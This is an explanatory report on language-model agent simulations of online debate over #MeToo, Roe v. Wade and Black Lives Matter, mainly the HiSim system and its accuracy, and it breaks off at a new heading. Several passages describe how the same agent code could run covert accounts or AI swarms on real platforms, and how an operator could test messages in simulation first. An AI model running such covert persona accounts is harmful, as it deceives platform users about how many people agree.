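# Language-model agents that simulate public opinion and their possible use to shape online debate about social movements

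## What are language-model agents, and what does it mean to simulate public opinion?

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a role, a memory and a list of allowed actions, then uses the model's output to determine what happens next. The language model itself is software that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In recent years researchers have used these agents as stand-ins for people, giving them survey questions and populating simulated social networks with them to study how attitudes spread. The debates researchers have recreated include those on Twitter (now X) over #MeToo, the end of *Roe v. Wade* and Black Lives Matter.

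*Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) presents HiSim, a simulation in which language models play influential Twitter users. The paper includes the complete instructions for playing one of them, a real activist whose name is masked. The program reads a feed and picks a post to share. Nobody outside the laboratory sees the result. If someone attached the same program to a live account, its posts would reach people with no reason to suspect that a program had chosen them.

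### The parts of an agent

Most designs combine a persona, a memory, some form of planning and a set of actions. The activist agent has all four.

The persona is a paragraph near the top of the prompt, the text the model receives at each turn. Mou and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write a description of a user from their bio, old tweets and activity figures. It describes a "highly active and influential activist" who likes to share ideas early and challenge other people's, and whose bio expresses support for Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Black Lives Matter and LGBTQ+ rights. (The simulation is set in January 2018, so the line about Biden and Harris seems to come from a later version of the bio.) Personas can be much simpler. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), the persona is a single sentence that places the agent at one of five points between -1, completely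 opposed to a statement, and 1, strongly convinced of it. The researcher supplies the agent's starting opinion.

Memory needs machinery of its own, because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. The surrounding program has to store what has happened and paste the useful pieces back into the prompt. The usual way of choosing those pieces comes from Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who gave every stored record three scores:

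- Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each simulated hour since the program last retrieved the record.
- Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model itself supplies on request. Cleaning up a room got a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation.

The program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them up and puts the highest-ranking records into the prompt. Once the importance of recent events adds up to more than 150, it also starts a process that Park and colleagues call reflection, in which it shows the model the latest 100 records, asks which questions the model could answer from them, and stores the model's conclusions as new memories. Reflection changes the characters' behavior. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a character named Klaus named the dormitory neighbor he passed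 most often when he had no reflections, but a fellow student who shared his interest in research when he had them.

In that design, an agent plans by drafting a whole day and then breaking it into smaller steps. The activist agent plans less far ahead, with the model writing one sentence of "thought" before each action. The agent can only post, retweet, reply, like, or do nothing.

In one full turn, the prompt gives the time as noon on January 7, 2018, and reports that guests at the Golden Globes, a Hollywood awards ceremony, wore black in solidarity with #MeToo and a related campaign, Time's Up. It lists the agent's recent memories, including its "like" for a post that criticized President Trump's endorsement of Roy Moore, a politician accused of sexual misconduct. It then shows five posts from the feed, each with a number and a time. The model returns two lines. The first is a thought that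 the show of solidarity fits the agent's progressive values, and the second is an action, retweeting post 356 without comment. The program parses the second line and adds the retweet to the simulated timeline, where the agent's followers can see it in the next round. A reply works the same way, except that the model also writes the text and the program delivers it to the other agent's notifications.

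Very little of this is specific to a laboratory. The code sends the line that names the action to a simulated timeline, but different code could send it to a real platform's posting interface. The account would still have to get past the platform's defenses, but the persona, the memory and the choice of what to post would stay the same.

### From averaging rules to a million agents

Opinion simulation is much older than language models. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) begins its history with Solomon Asch's work on group pressure in 1951 and arrives in 1974 at the best-known simple model, by Morris DeGroot. Both belong to the background of agent-based modeling, in which many simple units follow fixed rules and group patterns arise from their interaction. The units hold no views in any ordinary sense. Chuang and Rogers (2023), in *Computational Agent-based Models in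 Opinion Dynamics*, define an attitude as a number whose sign gives the side and whose size gives the strength. On a scale from -1 to 1, that number is the attitude score of the later Twitter simulations. DeGroot's rule for changing it is:

new attitude = old attitude + α × (weighted average of the others' attitudes − old attitude)

The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves toward the average opinion it hears. Suppose a neutral agent (0) with an α of 0.5 hears two equally weighted opinions, 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, so the agent moves to 0.25. Under this rule, no agent can move outside the range of opinions already present. Averaging can therefore show how a group comes to agree, but not how it becomes more extreme.

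Lorenz (2007) recounts in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* that two teams independently proposed a fix in 2000. Their agents respond only to opinions close to their own. If the neutral agent ignores anyone more than 0.3 away, it disregards the opinion at 0.8 and moves only to 0.1. In a large population, separate clusters can form that no longer affect one another. Such models take little computing power, and anyone can inspect the rule. But Chuang and Rogers note that researchers have rarely verified the exact formulas against data. A number also can't represent an argument or a testimony.

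Language models let simulated people express opinions in words. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, short first-person backstories based on real respondents to American surveys, including details such as party, ideology, race and age. Each human respondent got one artificial counterpart, and the researchers called the result a silicon sample. The method depends on taking the backstories from a representative survey, because the people who write on the internet, and so supply a model's training text, are not a cross-section of the public. In one test, humans and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Judges who did not know the source thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

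Argyle and colleagues cautioned that this does not mean the model can simulate a specific individual. A sample of the model's separate answers may also lack the variety of a sample of real people's answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example from a model further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. The model gave the same answer all 200 times it was asked for a single answer, but when asked once to describe the whole distribution, it correctly put the split at 70 to 30.

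A silicon sample only answers questions. The village that Park and colleagues built in 2023 was the first well-known attempt to let such characters interact with one another. It had 25 inhabitants, each starting from a one-paragraph description. The researchers gave one of them the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the invitation spread by conversation, and five agents turned up at the right café at the right time. People who study opinion took notice because nobody had scripted the spread of the news. However, the researchers tested whether the agents' behavior looked believable, which is a lower bar than matching what any real population would do.

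*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) addressed the harder problem of simulating individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the researchers put the transcripts into the agents' prompts. In the paper's November 2026 version, agents given both the interview and survey answers matched their person's responses to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 72.8% of the time. When the people themselves were asked again two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time. Agents given only demographic details were right 60.4% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer (59.3%). Many simulations still build their personas from demographics alone.

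Simulations also grew larger, partly because larger samples give more consistent results. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) repeated a simulation of movie ratings at several sizes on *GenSim*, a platform for 100,000 agents, and found that results varied far less from run to run when the sample was large. A larger sample does not, however, correct a bias that all the agents share. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a million agents with *OASIS*, which imitates X and Reddit. It includes a recommendation system that chooses what each agent sees, and it offers 21 actions. The largest run followed true and false news stories among 196 heavily followed agents and a million regular ones, and it took up to a week on 24 high-end graphics processors.

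*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in OASIS, not every action involves a call to a language model and not all agents are active at once. In the million-agent run, a regular agent had a 1% chance of becoming active at each of 60 steps, so more than half of these agents would never have acted. At three minutes per step, the run covered about three hours on the platform. Newer systems have more agents but also limit what they do. In *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 12 million artificial households made 24 million choices in under four hours on 14 processors, but the choices concerned household finance, and the households did not talk to each other. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent wave of platforms on which agents also do the research, from setting up the simulated world to reviewing the report.

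"Simulating public opinion" can mean producing a spread of survey answers, a set of attitude scores that shift over time, or a stream of invented posts. All of these outputs depend on assumptions that the researchers chose. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. Its agents remember only their last four encounters and hold opinions on a five-point scale, and it presents its findings as hypotheses about human groups that still need to be tested on humans.

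### Four uses that are easy to confuse

The same software can sit behind very different activities. What separates them is who reads the output and what those readers know.

| Use | Who reads the output | What the readers know |
|---|---|---|
| Closed simulation | Researchers and other programs | Every participant is a program |
| Silicon sample | Researchers, and anyone who later sees the figures | A model gave the answers, provided the researchers say so |
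| Disclosed bot | Users of a real platform | A program writes the posts |
| Covert account | Users of a real platform | Nothing; the account passes for a person |

HiSim, the village and OASIS are closed simulations, so they contain no people who could be misled. The same is true of *TeleTwin* (2026), which imitates the messaging platform Telegram so that researchers can test ways of detecting influence operations that run on language models. A silicon sample can mislead only if somebody presents its figures as a poll of real people. A disclosed bot and a covert account may run the same code and differ only in whether the profile page labels the account as a bot. Covert accounts can also work in groups. An AI swarm is a group of covert accounts that have lasting identities, share a goal and adapt to responses with little human direction.

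An operator could use a closed simulation to influence real debate by testing messages on it and then posting the most successful ones from covert accounts. Whether the testing would help depends on how closely the simulated responses match those of real people.

### Three movements and why they are exposed

Tarana Burke, an activist and survivor of sexual assault, started a movement called "Me too" in the mid-2000s (Fortune, 2017). The phrase became a mass hashtag on October 15, 2017, when the actress Alyssa Milano asked women who had experienced sexual harassment or assault to reply with the two words. Accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein were then filling the news. People used the hashtag more than 19 million times in English on Twitter over the following year, according to Pew Research Center. The second relevant episode is the Golden Globes ceremony of January 2018,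 where attendees wore black in support of the Time's Up campaign.

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion. Online debate over the end of *Roe* surged twice in 2022, first after a draft opinion leaked at the start of May and again after the Court overturned the decision on June 24. Mou and colleagues collected a week of tweets from each surge.

The hashtag #BlackLivesMatter first appeared in 2013, after a jury acquitted George Zimmerman, who had shot the Black teenager Trayvon Martin. Its largest surge came after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, 2020. In *#BlackLivesMatter surges on Twitter after George Floyd's death*, Anderson, Barthel and colleagues (2020) at Pew Research Center found nearly 8.8 million tweets with the hashtag on May 28 alone and roughly 47.8 million from May 26 to June 7. HiSim divides the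 surge into two phases, May 25 to June 1 and June 2 to June 9.

In movements like these, a minority of participants writes most of the posts. Pew Research Center found that one-quarter of users produced around three-quarters of the #BlackLivesMatter tweets over ten years. This makes the conversation easier to simulate, since a detailed model of a few accounts covers much of it. It also means that a manipulator needs far fewer accounts to be heard than the number of participants would suggest.

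Many participants also have good reasons to hide their names. Someone who describes an assault, an abortion or a clash with the police may face retaliation, so using a pseudonym is sensible. But pseudonyms also mean that readers cannot easily check that the writer exists. Asking for proof would drive away some of the people whose testimony the movement depends on.

Milano wanted to "give people a sense of the magnitude of the problem," so the number of people posting #MeToo was itself evidence for her point. Fortune (2017) reported that by the next morning, Facebook showed more than 6 million users "talking about" it. Readers take likes, retweets and hashtag totals as signs of how many people agree, and *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) cites experiments from 2006 and 2013 in which such popularity signals changed how people rated or consumed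 what they saw. Platforms count accounts, so their totals don't show how many people control those accounts.

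## How does a simulation of #MeToo, Roe v. Wade and Black Lives Matter work?

HiSim simulates about a week of a real Twitter debate among 1,000 of the users who took part. A language model plays 300 of them, the core users, and writes their posts. Each of the other 700, the ordinary users, is only an attitude score that a formula adjusts in every round. The researchers track the average score over the week and compare it with an average calculated from the real users' tweets.

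### Choosing the thousand users

Mou and colleagues downloaded about 5 million tweets on #MeToo, 23 million on *Roe* and 25 million on Black Lives Matter, using archives that other researchers had compiled. For each movement they picked two periods of about a week, one for tuning the simulation and one for testing it. The table gives the number of tweets in each final dataset.

| Movement | Tuning period | Testing period |
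|---|---|---|
| #MeToo | October 15–22, 2017 (18,638 tweets) | January 6–13, 2018 (13,291 tweets) |
| *Roe v. Wade* | May 2–9, 2022 (61,687 tweets) | June 24–July 1, 2022 (59,829 tweets) |
| Black Lives Matter | May 25–June 1, 2020 (10,710 tweets) | June 2–9, 2020 (21,480 tweets) |

(A caption in the paper places the Time's Up event at the 2019 Golden Globes, but the tweets are from January 2018.)

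For the core users, the researchers took the 100 most retweeted people and added 200 frequent tweeters from those people's networks. They drew the 700 ordinary users at random from everyone else who had tweeted in the period. The simulation could have handled more users, but the researchers also had to pay for labeling the real tweets they would compare it with.

So an "ordinary user" is someone who tweeted about the movement, and the simulation leaves out people who only read about it. The choice of leaders also relies on hindsight, because the researchers counted retweets in tweets from the events themselves. Anyone forecasting a debate on its first day would have to guess who would become influential.

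### What the program knows about a core user

A core user's profile starts with a name, gender, political leaning and account type. The researchers' software looks for these in the user's bio with strict text-matching rules, and GPT-3.5 infers whatever the rules miss. The twelve possible account types include journalist, activist, politician and "social bot".

The software then ranks users by how much they tweet and how many followers they have. On each measure the bottom 60% count as low, the next 30% as moderate and the top 10% as high. Finally, it gives each user one or more communication roles, from a scheme associated with the public relations firm Edelman:

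- An idea starter posts original content and gets conversations going.
- An amplifier collects other people's ideas and likes to be the first to share them.
- A curator takes up other people's ideas in order to support, question or dismiss them.
- A commentator joins in on subjects he or she feels strongly about, and retweets a lot.
- A viewer mostly reads.

All this goes into the description that opens the prompt. The activist described earlier seems to be part amplifier and part curator, since the description contains phrases from both.

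Each core user has two stores of memory. One holds the real person's tweets from before the event, and the other records what the agent does and sees during the simulation. HiSim takes three memory scores and a reflection step from the 2023 village simulation, and adds a fourth score, immediacy, which is higher for anything that needs a quick response.

The real tweets tie the agent to a particular person only at the start. From the second round on, nearly everything new it reads comes from other agents.

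### A week in fourteen rounds

In each round, the program shows a core user the newest posts from the accounts it follows, its own recent posts, and any replies addressed to it. There is no recommendation algorithm. The agent then takes one of its five actions, as in the turn described earlier.

The researchers also give the agents news. In the *Roe* simulation, according to Zhang and colleagues, the agents learn of the Supreme Court's decision at step 0 and of arrests at protests at step 11. In the #MeToo simulation, they learn about the black clothing at the Golden Globes and President Trump's endorsement of Roy Moore. Mou and colleagues added the endorsement because people discussed it in the real tweets. That is sensible for a replay, but it means the researchers told the agents part of what people were going to talk about.

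A few agents tried to retweet the news item, although the researchers had stressed that it was not a tweet. Others retweeted their own posts round after round. The researchers traced the repetition to their sample of 1,000 Twitter users, which left some agents following nobody else in the simulation and with little to read except their own posts.

The length of a round is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give it as 12 hours, so that 14 rounds make seven days, but the posts in the sample prompt that Mou and colleagues published are 8 hours apart, which would make 14 rounds less than five days. In the first version of their paper, Mou and colleagues estimated the length by comparing the peaks and valleys of the simulated attitudes with the real ones. In the final version, they base it on the average time between users' real posts. If they kept the first estimate, some of the agreement in timing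 between the simulated and real curves results from how they chose the length of a round.

### How an ordinary user's score changes

A rule for ordinary users has to settle whom a user hears, what the other person conveys, and how far the user then moves. HiSim keeps the second part simple, since everyone conveys their exact score. For the rest, Mou and colleagues tested five rules from the older research on opinion dynamics. The most basic is bounded confidence, the rule from 2000 under which people respond only to opinions close to their own:

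new score = old score + α × (score heard − old score), if the gap between the two scores is smaller than ε

Here α is the step size and ε is the tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.4, the step size is 0.3, and a post scores 0.5. A mild supporter at 0.2 is 0.3 away from the post, which is within the tolerance, so the supporter moves 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 toward it, to 0.29. A mild opponent at -0.3 is 0.8 away and doesn't move.

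| Rule | Whom the user hears in a round | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | One random user within the tolerance | Moves part of the way toward that score |
| Hegselmann-Krause | Every user within the tolerance | Moves to the average of their scores and its own |
| Relative agreement | One random user | Moves further the more their two ranges of opinion overlap |
| Social judgement | One random user | Moves toward a close score and away from a distant one |
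| Lorenz | One random user | Moves toward the score, and also in the direction that the message favors |

(The paper's appendix prints the difference between the scores backwards for Hegselmann-Krause and relative agreement, which would drive users apart. The descriptions here follow its text.)

As the appendix defines them, all five rules use the whole simulated population. Who follows whom on Twitter affects what core users read, but not these formulas. Three of the rules choose one user at random, with equal probability. Because 300 of the 1,000 users are core users, these rules choose a core user about 30% of the time, and one with millions of followers is no more likely to be chosen than one with a few thousand.

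**Relative agreement** gives each user a range of opinion around their score. Every user starts with a range of 0.2 on either side. A listener at 0.2 therefore covers 0 to 0.4 and a speaker at 0.3 covers 0.1 to 0.5, so their ranges overlap by 0.3. Dividing the overlap by the speaker's 0.2 and subtracting 1 gives 0.5, so the listener moves half as far as under bounded confidence. The listener doesn't move if the overlap is smaller than the speaker's 0.2, which would happen with a speaker at 0.5, where the overlap is only 0.1.

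**Social judgement** adds backlash by using one threshold for acceptance and a second for rejection. With the numbers from the first example and a rejection threshold of 0.7, the supporter still moves from 0.2 to 0.29. The opponent at -0.3 is 0.8 away from the post, far enough for it to count as offensive, and moves 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 away from the post, to -0.54. The supportive post therefore lowers the average of the two from -0.05 to -0.125.

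Users move away from an opinion only when it differs from their own by more than a set threshold. In the #MeToo simulation, the tuned threshold was 0.90, so a user at -0.5 who heard an opinion of 0.5 would move further away from it. For Black Lives Matter it was 1.50. For *Roe* it was 1.90 on a scale only 2 wide, so only users at almost opposite extremes could repel each other. The researchers kept the settings that best reproduced the average and spread of attitudes in one week of tweets. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same average, so the high threshold for *Roe* isn't good evidence that real arguments about abortion rarely cause a backlash.

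**The Lorenz rule**, published by Jan Lorenz and two colleagues in 2021, is the most elaborate. If a is the listener's score and m is the message, it runs:

change = α × credibility × (1 − a²) × similarity × [ρ × (m − a) + (1 − ρ) × m]

The factor (1 − a²), which assumes a scale from −1 to 1, makes people with extreme views harder to move. Similarity shrinks as the gap between message and listener grows. The brackets contain two forces. The first pulls the listener toward the message, as in the other rules. The second, reinforcement, pushes the listener in the direction the message leans, even if the listener already holds a stronger view. The number ρ sets the balance between the two.

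If a supporter at 0.6 reads a milder post at 0.5 from a fully credible source, the effect depends on which movement is being simulated. With the values tuned for #MeToo, where ρ is 0.9, the pull toward the post is stronger than reinforcement, and the supporter moderates slightly, to about 0.597. With the values tuned for Black Lives Matter, where ρ is 0.3, reinforcement is stronger, and the supporter becomes more extreme, rising to about 0.620.

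The researchers tuned the settings without the language model because running it for hundreds of combinations would have cost too much. They used the formulas to simulate all 1,000 users during the tuning period, then carried the best settings over to the combined simulation. Adding the core users improved the correlation with the real trend for every rule and every movement.

### From a post to a number

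Core users produce text, but the formulas accept only numbers, so HiSim converts the posts into numbers. GPT-3.5 classifies each post as supportive of, opposed to or neutral toward the movement, which gives the direction of the attitude. TextBlob, a sentiment-analysis tool, gives its strength.

The researchers checked samples of GPT-3.5's labels by hand and found 0.93 consistency on stance. The strength scores are less reliable, because emotional language is a poor guide to how firmly someone holds a view. A survivor who describes an assault in flat, factual terms could get a score near zero. HiSim uses the same two tools to score the real tweets, so the simulated and real averages could match closely despite this problem.

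Zhang and colleagues connect the two groups through "mirror agents". Each core user has a mirror agent among the formula-driven users. In each round, the program replaces the mirror agent's attitude with the score of what the core user has just written, and ordinary users respond to the mirror agent as they would to anyone else. They receive only the score, so an argument, a joke and a testimony can all have the same effect on them if each is scored 0.5.

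Ordinary users in HiSim do not influence core users. Mou and colleagues call this effect "subtle" and leave it out. That is hard to accept for #MeToo, because Alyssa Milano asked people to reply so that their number would make an impression. In HiSim, the number of ordinary users who support the movement has no effect on core users. Ordinary users also receive no news directly. When the simulated Supreme Court overturns *Roe*, the news can reach the 700 ordinary users only through the scores of what core users write.

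HiSim assumes that leaders influence ordinary users and cannot produce the opposite result. When its simulated users follow the leaders, this is therefore not evidence that leaders steer social movements. A close match with real data would not prove it either, because real leaders and followers may have reacted to the same news at the same time.

Because the simulation assumes that core users never respond to ordinary ones, the researchers could run the language model once, save its posts, and simulate the ordinary users ten times using those posts.

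Later designs keep the two groups but let users move between them. *DynamiX* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) chooses new core users at every step. It scores each user by multiplying their reach, counted in followers and followers' followers, by a measure of how much their followers' attitudes vary. *GASim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) picks the 100 users out of 10,000 whose neighbors hold the most varied opinions. An ordinary user can therefore become a leader during a debate, as happens on real platforms.

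Zhou and colleagues blame HiSim's fixed leaders for the "extreme and one-sided shifts" it produced when they ran it on a debate about Donald Trump and Russian interference in the 2016 election. But their own tests suggest that the formulas for ordinary users matter more than the choice of leaders. The correlation between their system's results and the real trend fell from 0.43 to 0.25 when they went back to choosing leaders by follower count, and to -0.10 when they kept the changing leaders but replaced their trained network for ordinary users with the Lorenz rule.

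### Three changes to the feed

Mou and colleagues also used the #MeToo simulation to test whether a platform could weaken echo chambers, in which people mostly read views like their own, without restricting what anyone says. They tried showing core users opposing opinions, showing them neutral opinions, and setting up public spaces for discussion by encouraging them to post under shared hashtags.

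They measured the results by homogeneity and toxicity, where lower scores are better. Homogeneity is the similarity between what an agent writes and what the accounts it follows write. Toxicity is a score from Perspective, an automated tool for rating abusive language.

| Change to the feed | Homogeneity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing opinions | 0.8551 | 0.1426 |
| Neutral opinions | 0.8580 | 0.1296 |
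| Public discussion spaces | 0.8962 | 0.1163 |

Opposing opinions produced the most varied and most toxic conversation, while public spaces made it calmest but most uniform. The researchers conclude that all three changes reduce echo chambers and that opposing opinions can increase toxicity. But the results don't include an unchanged feed, so readers can't check whether any of the changes improved on it.

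The gaps are also small, and there are reasons to doubt they would carry over to people. The figures describe only the 300 core users, because ordinary users write nothing, and one language model writes for all 300. In the sample prompt, several posts from different accounts use nearly the same sentences about solidarity or Trump's endorsement, so some of the measured homogeneity probably comes from the model's style. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that language models are more polite and respectful than real social media users, so a simulated argument is a doubtful guide to how a real one would turn out.

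HiSim's feed shows the newest posts from a fixed list of accounts. It leaves out the recommendation algorithm, which probably has the most influence on what people see on a modern platform. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lists later, more ambitious simulations that compare whole recommendation algorithms, increase personalization step by step, or let agents change whom they follow.

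### Why only 300 users get a language model

Simulating one event cost Mou and colleagues 20 to 30 dollars and, according to the first version of their paper, took 5.7 hours on average. With 300 core users and 14 rounds, the model takes 4,200 turns, and a turn can require several calls because the model also helps manage the agent's memory. Using the model for all 1,000 users would take 14,000 turns. A formula costs almost nothing to run, but using the model to simulate the millions of people who posted about these movements would be extremely expensive.

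In a larger test with 10,000 agents, Zhou and colleagues counted 24.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) when a language model played every agent, and about 317,000 with HiSim's division of labor. *GASim*, which also manages memories without a language model, used about 62,000.

Simulating ordinary users takes somewhat longer than it first appeared. Mou and colleagues found that adding more of them hardly lengthened a run, and expected that to hold until the population reached the millions. But when Zhou and colleagues tested HiSim, ordinary users accounted for 84 of the run's 402 minutes, because the program updates them one after another. At that rate, a million would take more than 100 hours.

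Using a language model for only some users still saves computation, and other researchers have reached the same conclusion. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) describes running a language model for everyone as "both costly and unnecessary". Its system, which predicts how information spreads from user to user, runs the model for a selected group and uses a less computationally demanding neural network to extend the results to the rest.

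The usual justification for dividing users this way is that a small minority writes most of the posts. That is a good reason to spend the money on that minority, but it doesn't support any particular formula for how everyone else changes their minds. In HiSim, such formulas govern 70% of the population.

### What SocioVerse2 adds

Zhang and colleagues, a larger team that includes all three of HiSim's creators, released SocioVerse2 in September 2026. It rebuilds the movement simulation inside a general platform that can also model subjects such as housing segregation or consumer confidence. It adds new tools for running experiments but no new results on the three movements, and the figures it gives for them come from the 2024 paper.

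The platform treats any simulation as a population, an environment and a "behavior function" that turns what an agent sees into an action. The researcher can replace each part separately. The behavior function can be a formula, a language model or, as in HiSim, a mixture of the two. Every step has the same five phases. The program activates any scheduled news or events, then shows each agent what it can see. The agents choose their actions, and the program applies them all at once and saves a complete record.

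The saved record makes it possible to branch a run. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an eight-step simulation of spreading opinions. They stop after step 4 and continue it twice, once with a media campaign at step 5 and once without. The program doesn't ask the model to repeat the first four steps. It replays the recorded actions and refills the agents' memories from them, so both branches start from exactly the same situation and the researcher pays only for the later steps. The effect of the campaign at any later step is then:

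effect = outcome in the branch with the campaign − outcome in the branch without it

Nobody can rerun a real movement to see what would have happened if one event had been different, for example if the Supreme Court's draft opinion overturning *Roe* had never leaked.

Branching would also provide the comparison that HiSim's feed experiment lacks. Zhang and colleagues describe each of the three feed changes as a branch of an uninterrupted run, but they repeat the experiment's original conclusion without giving figures for that run.

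They attribute any difference between two branches to the intervention alone. The branches' shared history can't explain a difference, but language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so two branches may drift apart even if they are set up identically. The drift could be large. Mou and colleagues found that raising the setting that controls how random the model's answers are could make "a huge difference" to the overall results. A researcher would need to run each branch several times and check that the gap between the branches is larger than the gaps between runs of the same branch.

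SocioVerse2 also partly addresses the problem of hindsight. It can use 21 sources of news and statistics and restrict a simulation to what was public on a given date. It draws its populations from about 10 million profiles of real users, roughly 1 million from X and 9 million from the Chinese platform RedNote. It saves every change to a study as a separate version, so a researcher can replace the Lorenz rule with social judgement and see exactly what changes.

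Zhang and colleagues say that a comparison between branches holds only under the model's assumptions, and that claims about the real world need outside evidence. In the movement simulation, ordinary users can never answer the leaders, and under four of the five rules a supportive message can never make an opponent more opposed. A message being tested for a real campaign could look safe in every branch because the program cannot represent what might go wrong with it.

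## How closely do simulated users and crowds match the real ones?

Mou and colleagues tested whether each language-model agent in HiSim reacted as the real person had, and whether the average attitude of the simulated crowd moved with the real average. The scores on both tests look good, but a program that always gives the same answer would score better on much of the individual test, and the crowd test has too few data points to show much.

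### Imitating one user at a time

For the individual test, the researchers gave each agent the real context its human counterpart had faced and compared its response with what that person tweeted. The comparison covered stance (support, neutral or oppose), type of content (a call for action, a testimony, an opinion, a reference to a third party, or something else) and whether each posted or retweeted. The researchers left out tweets of fewer than ten words and bare reposts of news articles because these are hard to label.

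On #MeToo, the agents had the right stance 96.8% of the time. This figure is the accuracy, and a high one comes easily when nearly all the real posts take the same side. Mou and colleagues therefore also report macro F1, which gives rare stances as much weight as common ones. For each stance, F1 combines precision (the share of the program's answers of that kind that are right) with recall (the share of real posts of that kind that it catches):

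F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the three F1 scores and runs from 0 to 1. The agents got only 0.340 on #MeToo.

Suppose 96.8% of the real posts supported the movement and a program always answers "support". Its accuracy is 0.968. For "support", its precision is 0.968 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.984. It never answers "neutral" or "oppose", so its F1 is 0 for both. Its macro F1 is 0.984 ÷ 3, or about 0.328, which is almost the same as the agents' score.

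This example assumes a share of 96.8%, but the true share, based on the counts in the paper's appendix, is 97.8% (2,166 of 2,214 posts). The program that always answers "support" would make 48 mistakes, while the agents made about 71. The same counts can be used to calculate how a fixed answer would do on every part of the test.

| Accuracy | #MeToo | *Roe v. Wade* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
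| Stance: agents | 96.8% | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Stance: always "support" | 97.8% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Content: agents | 70.1% | 64.2% | 73.5% |
| Content: always "reference to a third party" | 80.9% | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Post or retweet: agents | 73.1% | 66.7% | 78.0% |
| Post or retweet: always "retweet" | 80.9% | 93.5% | 91.3% |

(The fixed answers for content and behavior score the same because the appendix lists exactly as many references to third parties as retweets. The researchers seem to have put every retweet in that category.)

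The agents do a little better than the fixed answer on macro F1. For stance, they scored 0.340, 0.336 and 0.374 on the three movements, against about 0.33. For posting or retweeting, they beat the fixed answer on #MeToo and Black Lives Matter but not on *Roe*. The agents therefore capture something about how users differ, but their high stance accuracy is not evidence that they capture the views of the individual users they simulate. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have trouble expressing any stance other than support.

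The researchers also measured how close the agents' posts were in meaning to the real ones and got scores between 0.81 and 0.84, where 1 is identical. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how close two different people's posts about the same event would be. When the researchers removed activity and influence levels from the agents' profiles, the score for Black Lives Matter fell from 0.84 to 0.77, so including them seems to help. The agents rarely produced testimony, which Mou and colleagues attribute to the agents' lack of offline experience. This is a serious gap for #MeToo, which began as a request for testimony.

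### Following the crowd

For the crowd test, Mou and colleagues ran all 14 rounds and compared the simulated average attitude with the real one at each step. Their main measure was the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two curves rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and -1 when they move in exact proportion but in opposite directions. They tested each of the five opinion formulas on all three movements, once with the formula simulating all 1,000 users and once with a language model playing the 300 core users. The correlation was higher with the language model in all 15 comparisons.

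The table shows the best result of each kind. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, calculated for this report from the published correlations and the 14 time steps.

| Movement | Best formula alone | Best formula with core users |
|---|---|---|
| #MeToo | 0.483 (-0.06 to 0.81) | 0.724 (0.31 to 0.91) |
| *Roe v. Wade* | 0.733 (0.33 to 0.91) | 0.758 (0.38 to 0.92) |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.448 (-0.11 to 0.79) | 0.605 (0.11 to 0.86) |

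The usual method for such an interval converts the correlation r to a quantity whose errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with standard error 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For the #MeToo result, z is 0.916. With n = 14 the standard error is 0.30, so the interval for z runs from 0.325 to 1.507, which corresponds to correlations from 0.31 to 0.91. The data are therefore about as consistent with a simulation that follows public opinion closely as with one that barely follows it. Even this interval is too narrow, because the method assumes that the 14 steps are independent, but each step starts from the attitudes left by the previous one.

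Improvement in all 15 comparisons is weaker evidence against chance than it may seem, because there are only three real curves, and all five formulas for a movement are compared with the same one. The formulas running alone also received no news, because only core users receive it, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the language model and how much from the news. A fairer comparison would use a formula that shifts everyone's score when the news breaks.

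Correlation also doesn't measure whether the simulated and real curves are at the same level. When the researchers added core users, the error in the average attitude grew in 8 of the 15 pairings. For Black Lives Matter, the error of the formula with the best correlation rose from 0.004 to 0.038. Mou and colleagues explain that the model tends to write posts with a clear stance, which makes the simulated crowd too supportive. These errors are small on a scale from -1 to 1, but the ordinary users' starting scores come from their own tweets in the period, which makes it easier to get the average nearly right.

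The results also depend on how random the model's answers are. Mou and colleagues used the least random setting, 0, for their main results. At a setting of 1, the best #MeToo correlation from the table fell from 0.724 to 0.483, the same as the best formula achieved without a language model, while the *Roe* correlation rose from 0.758 to 0.877. Neither setting is obviously right for imitating people.

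### What the "real" curve measures

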